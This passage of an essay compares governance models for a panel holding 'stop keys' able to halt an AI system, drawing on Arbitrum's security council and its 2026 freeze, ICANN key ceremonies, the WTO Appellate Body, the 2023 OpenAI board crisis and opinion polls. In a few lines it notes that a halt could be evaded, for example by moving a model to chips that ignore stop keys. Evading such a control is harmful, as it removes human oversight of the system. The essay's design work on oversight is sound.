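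A lottery is useful mainly for reducing the harm from a biased pool. Suppose an operator has placed six compliant people in a vetted pool of 60. It could seat all six if it chose the seven-member panel itself, but with a public draw, the chance that three or more of them get seats is about 1.7 percent. Drawing separately within each region or class would keep the panel balanced.

The Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes technical standards for the internet, uses a lottery to pick the people who choose its leaders. It draws the ten voting members of its nominating committee at random from volunteers who have recently taken part in its work, and no more than two may share an employer. The committee then chooses candidates for leadership posts, and a separate body confirms them. Lobbyists can't know in advance whom to approach, but the leaders are still chosen on merit. An appointing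 body for stop keys could work the same way, with labs, governments and civil society each contributing volunteers.

### Arbitrum's elected council

Several blockchain networks already give a small elected group emergency powers. One is Arbitrum, which is built on Ethereum and governed by the Arbitrum DAO, a body in which holders of the ARB token get one vote per token. *The Amended Constitution of the ArbitrumDAO* provides for a 12-member Security Council. Any nine members can change the network's software immediately in a security emergency, but the council must then publish a report on what it did and why.

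Token holders elect six members at a time, in a process that takes seven weeks:

1. For a week, any member of the DAO may stand, except those already on the council in the half that is not up for election.
2. In the second week, token holders nominate candidates. If there are more than six, each needs support from at least 0.1 percent of the tokens eligible to vote.
3. For two weeks, the Arbitrum Foundation, which supports the network, checks the candidates and removes any who fail.
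4. Token holders vote for three weeks. Votes count in full during the first week, then steadily lose weight until they count for nothing at the end.

The declining weight makes it harder to swing the result with a large block of votes at the last moment. Arbitrum DAO's *Security Council* explains that token holders have extended members' terms from one year to two. Token holders can also remove a member early if five-sixths of the votes are in favour and enough tokens are voted. Nine council members together can do the same.

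No more than three of the 12 members should come from one organization or group of related organizations. An action needs nine members, so three cannot block it on their own. The constitution also advises against electing anyone with a serious conflict of interest, such as a tie to a competitor.

A nine-of-12 quorum protects well against misuse but is hard to reach quickly. If each member independently had an 80 percent chance of responding in time, the council would fall short of nine about 21 percent of the time. That failure rate may be acceptable for a network whose members are used to being on call, but it is too high for a stop command.

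Arbitrum also had to correct a flaw in its quorums. Seven council members could once approve routine changes, which took effect after a delay meant to let nine members cancel a bad one. But both groups were drawn from the same 12 people, as Arbitrum DAO acknowledged in a proposal to fix the rule. Once seven had agreed, only five remained to object, so the council was only as secure as the lower quorum. Routine changes now need nine signatures as well. If a stop key scheme lets a second panel reverse the first, the two panels must have different members.

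The elections have a weaker claim to legitimacy than the word "election" suggests. Each token carries one vote, so the largest holders have the most influence and people who keep savings on the network without owning tokens have no vote. An election for AI keyholders would face the same problem. If customers voted in proportion to their spending, the companies that depended most on the system would choose the people able to halt it.

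### The freeze of April 2026

On April 18, 2026, hackers stole about $292 million from Kelp DAO, a cryptocurrency service. Within three days, Arbitrum's Security Council froze 30,766 ether, worth about $71 million, that the thieves had moved to the Arbitrum network. The council's *Security Council Emergency Action* (2026) explains that it briefly replaced a piece of the network's software with a version that could issue transactions in someone else's name. It used this version to send the ether to an address the thieves did not control, then restored the original. Law enforcement had provided information about who stole the money, according to ForkLog's *Arbitrum freezes 30,766 ETH amid probe into Kelp hack* (2026).

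Most people who replied on Arbitrum's forum approved of the freeze, but several worried about how it worked. The council had shown that it could act in the name of any user, and the software did not limit this power to stolen money. Contributors asked for written rules on when the council may act, who may request action and what prevents abuse. The constitution limits emergency powers to a "true security emergency" and gives examples, but it lets the council decide whether one exists.

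The forum's reaction fits the distinction between a good result and a fair procedure. People accepted this freeze because the theft was obvious and almost everyone wanted the money back, but they had no assurance about how a less obvious case would be decided. Decisions to halt an AI system will often be less obvious, since the evidence of danger may be technical, disputed or secret. Keyholders will need published criteria before their first halt, because people will doubt that criteria written afterwards are neutral.

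Unfreezing the money was harder. The council left that decision to the token holders, and The Block's *Arbitrum DAO approves $70 million ETH release for Kelp DAO recovery* (2026) reported on May 8 that about 91 percent of the votes cast favored sending the money to a fund for victims of the theft. By then, a lawyer had claimed the money on behalf of people with US court judgments against North Korea. They argued that it was North Korea's because investigators had attributed the theft to North Korean hackers. The Defiant's *Lawyer Attempts to Seize Frozen ETH Linked to Kelp Exploit* recounts that the lawyer served the court papers by posting them on Arbitrum's forum. The court order barred Arbitrum from moving the money until the claims were resolved.

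The creditors' case treated the DAO as a general partnership, according to ForkLog's *New York court bars Arbitrum from unfreezing 30000 stolen ETH*. In a general partnership, each partner can be personally liable for the group's debts. A stop key panel without a proper legal form could expose its members to the same risk, and a lawsuit over a halt could be worth far more than $71 million. Keyholders who feared losing their homes would hesitate to sign, so the law that creates the panel should protect them from personal liability for good-faith decisions.

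The council of the Ethereum Name Service, which gives blockchain addresses readable names, has much narrower powers. It can only cancel malicious proposals. ENS DAO held a vote to confirm its eight members by name, and the suggested quorum is four. The designers worried that an attacker who took over the whole council could cancel every proposal, including one to abolish the council, so they let anyone end its power after two years. A stop key panel could have a similar expiry date, so that keeping it would take a fresh decision. The rules should require a public vote on renewal well before that date, because an operator would otherwise have an incentive to stall until the panel expired.

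### How empty seats can disable a panel

A party that can't abolish a panel may be able to leave it without members by blocking appointments. The WTO's Appellate Body, which heard appeals in trade disputes, had seven seats and needed three members for each appeal. Any WTO member state could block an appointment. The United States blocked the reappointment of one member in 2016 and all appointments from 2017 onwards. It complained that the body exceeded its mandate, missed its deadlines and let members finish cases after their terms had ended. By December 2019 only one member was left, too few to hear an appeal, and that member's term ended in November 2020.

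A state that loses a case can still appeal, which suspends the ruling against it for as long as nobody can hear the appeal. The United States brought this about without leaving the WTO, changing a treaty or dismissing anyone. In 2020 the European Union and a group of other members set up a substitute, but it binds only those that join.

The American complaints had some basis, and other governments shared some of them. But if any one party can block appointments, it can do so whether it has a fair complaint or wants to escape judgment. By Buchanan and Keohane's standard, critics should have had some way to contest the body's conduct without shutting it down.

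If a stop command needs five of seven signatures, three empty seats make a halt impossible. Arbitrum's rules have a similar weakness. Its 12-member council needs nine votes to act in an emergency or to fill an empty seat. If token holders removed four members at once, the remaining eight could do neither and would have to wait for an election.

No single party should be able to veto an appointment. Keyholders should stay until their successors take over, and this should be written into the rules from the start, given the American objection to members who stayed on. If the appointing body leaves a seat empty for a set period, such as 60 days, a reserve should fill it automatically. Under an expiring licence, empty seats would halt the system instead of protecting it from being stopped, so the operator would want them filled quickly. But a rival or a hostile government could then cause a halt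 by refusing to appoint anyone.

### OpenAI's board in November 2023

Even full legal authority may also be ineffective if the people who must carry out a decision reject it. On November 17, 2023, the board of the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. It said only that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with the board, and gave no examples. The board had the power to dismiss him, and its outside directors owned no shares in the company.

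More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees then signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, unless the board resigned. Ilya Sutskever, one of the four directors who had voted for the dismissal, signed it too. Altman returned within five days, and three of those four directors left the board. A law firm's review later found that the directors had acted within their discretion, but that Altman's conduct had not required his dismissal.

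Money may explain part of the revolt, since employees were about to sell shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. But the board's silence also left its supporters with no explanation to defend. Buchanan and Keohane consider public justification an essential part of transparency, especially for an institution's most consequential decisions.

The board had to rely on employees to accept a new chief executive, whereas a stop key acts on the machine directly. This makes a halt easier to start, but not necessarily easier to maintain. Engineers who thought the halt was absurd could move the model to older chips that do not check for stop keys, and customers could press the government to overrule the panel. Keyholders should therefore publish at least a short explanation within hours, leaving out details that would help an attacker. The operator's senior staff and main investors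 could also agree in writing, before any emergency, to accept the panel's decisions while a review is under way.

### Whether ICANN's representatives earn trust

Some specialists doubted from the start that ICANN's community representatives would matter. Just before the first ceremony, the security consultant Thierry Moreau wrote in CircleID's *DNSSEC Root Signature, Almost There!* that the role was a good attempt at "formal transparency, but far from essential". Moreau argued that people had reason to fear forged root signatures only if they distrusted the US government and its partners and expected an attack aimed at their own traffic, because wider misuse of the key would cause a visible failure. Moreau would have accepted insiders as representatives if too few outsiders had volunteered.

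Moreau was probably right that the risk was small for most users. But many people outside the United States distrusted the US government. ICANN most needed to reassure these people, and insiders could not have done so.

Burkov considered crypto officers witnesses, "not Key holders or keepers". He also questioned the need for recovery key share holders, because officers could help create a new root key after a catastrophe. On this view, the share holders' role was more psychological or political than practical. That underestimates how hard it is to change the key, since computers around the world first need a copy of the new one. ICANN's first planned replacement was delayed by a year, to October 2018, because of doubts about whether network operators were ready. A working backup of the existing key could avoid a rushed replacement.

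Davies defended ICANN's other safeguards to Myasoedov in 2020 by pointing out that outside auditors had approved the operation without reservations every year since 2010. Davies added that if people thought trust depended critically on the representatives, IANA had either explained its other controls badly or needed to do more.

Buchanan and Keohane argue that transparency requires information to be affordable, understandable and available to people motivated to use it. The published footage, software and logs do well on this test. Few members of the public would watch hours of a key ceremony, but specialists around the world can, and ICANN's staff can't predict who will check which detail. Buchanan and Keohane call this "productive uncertainty" and think it encourages insiders to behave.

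There is little direct evidence that the representatives themselves add trust. Most replies to ICANN's 2014 consultation came from representatives and backups. Network operators kept using the root key's signatures after the 2020 ceremony was held without officers in the room. This supports Moreau's argument, although the officers had cooperated.

The representatives make misuse easier to detect, even though staff could bypass them. A stop key is better judged by what happens when the keyholders and the operator disagree than by how many people watch. If the operator can go ahead anyway, the keyholders are only witnesses. Calling them keyholders would then fail Buchanan and Keohane's requirement that an institution's conduct match its claims, and might reassure the public enough to weaken support for a real safeguard.

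### Whom the public would trust to stop AI

Opinion polls measure legitimacy in the sociological sense. The table below compares questions from the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) and, for the United Kingdom, the Ada Lovelace Institute's *7 in 10 say laws and regulations would increase their comfort* (2025).

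| Poll | Sample | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Institute | 1,007 likely US voters, June 2026 | Should the most powerful AI systems have a guaranteed off switch? | 86% agree, 6% disagree |
| AI Policy Institute | Same | Should the government or companies lead on safety standards? | 62% government, 24% companies |
| Verasight | 1,690 US adults, June 2026 | Should the federal government have authority to block the release of an AI system found to pose a risk? | 80% support |
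| Quinnipiac University Poll | US adults, September 2026 | How much do you trust the leaders of AI companies? | 24% a lot or some, 74% not so much or none |
| Ada Lovelace Institute | 3,513 UK adults, October and November 2024 | How important is it that the government or regulators can stop the use of an AI product that poses a risk of serious harm? | 88% important |

(The questions are paraphrased.)

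The wording probably inflates some of these results. The off-switch question mentioned no drawbacks, and people tend to agree with statements that pollsters put to them. Support was lower when the AI Policy Institute made people choose between two leaders. The institute also drew its sample from online panels that people join by choice, whereas the British researchers recruited theirs at random. Verasight asked about a case in which somebody has already found a risk, but finding the risk is often the hardest part of the decision.

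Americans want the government to have power over AI but have little confidence in the people who would use it. In an Associated Press and NORC poll reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. But 67 percent disapproved of President Trump's handling of AI, and few thought either party was better on the issue. Party loyalty may also affect trust in a government keyholder. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) found that Democrats had become more doubtful than Republicans about the government's ability to regulate AI. A panel that depended on one government could therefore lose much of its public support after an election.

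Independent bodies get more public support. In Verasight's survey, 89 percent supported review of the most powerful systems by independent evaluators before release. NatCen's *How does the public feel about Artificial Intelligence (AI)?* reports that 58 percent in the British survey thought an independent regulator should ensure that AI is used safely, although adults under 45 leaned more towards companies. But "independent" is an attractive word, and none of these questions specified who would appoint the evaluators or regulators.

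Public opinion research offers some support for a mixed panel of keyholders. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), based on a September survey of 2,051 US adults, found that people wanted companies and the government to manage AI together. Brookings' *What the public thinks about AI and the implications for governance* reviewed American and British research and concluded that people trust neither companies nor government to regulate AI effectively alone. But people who want the two to cooperate may not want each to hold a key.

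None of these polls described a panel of keyholders, so they can't show which way of appointing keyholders the public would accept. A more useful survey would describe several panels, including who appointed each and what would be lost in a halt, and then ask people whether they would accept a halt they thought was a mistake.
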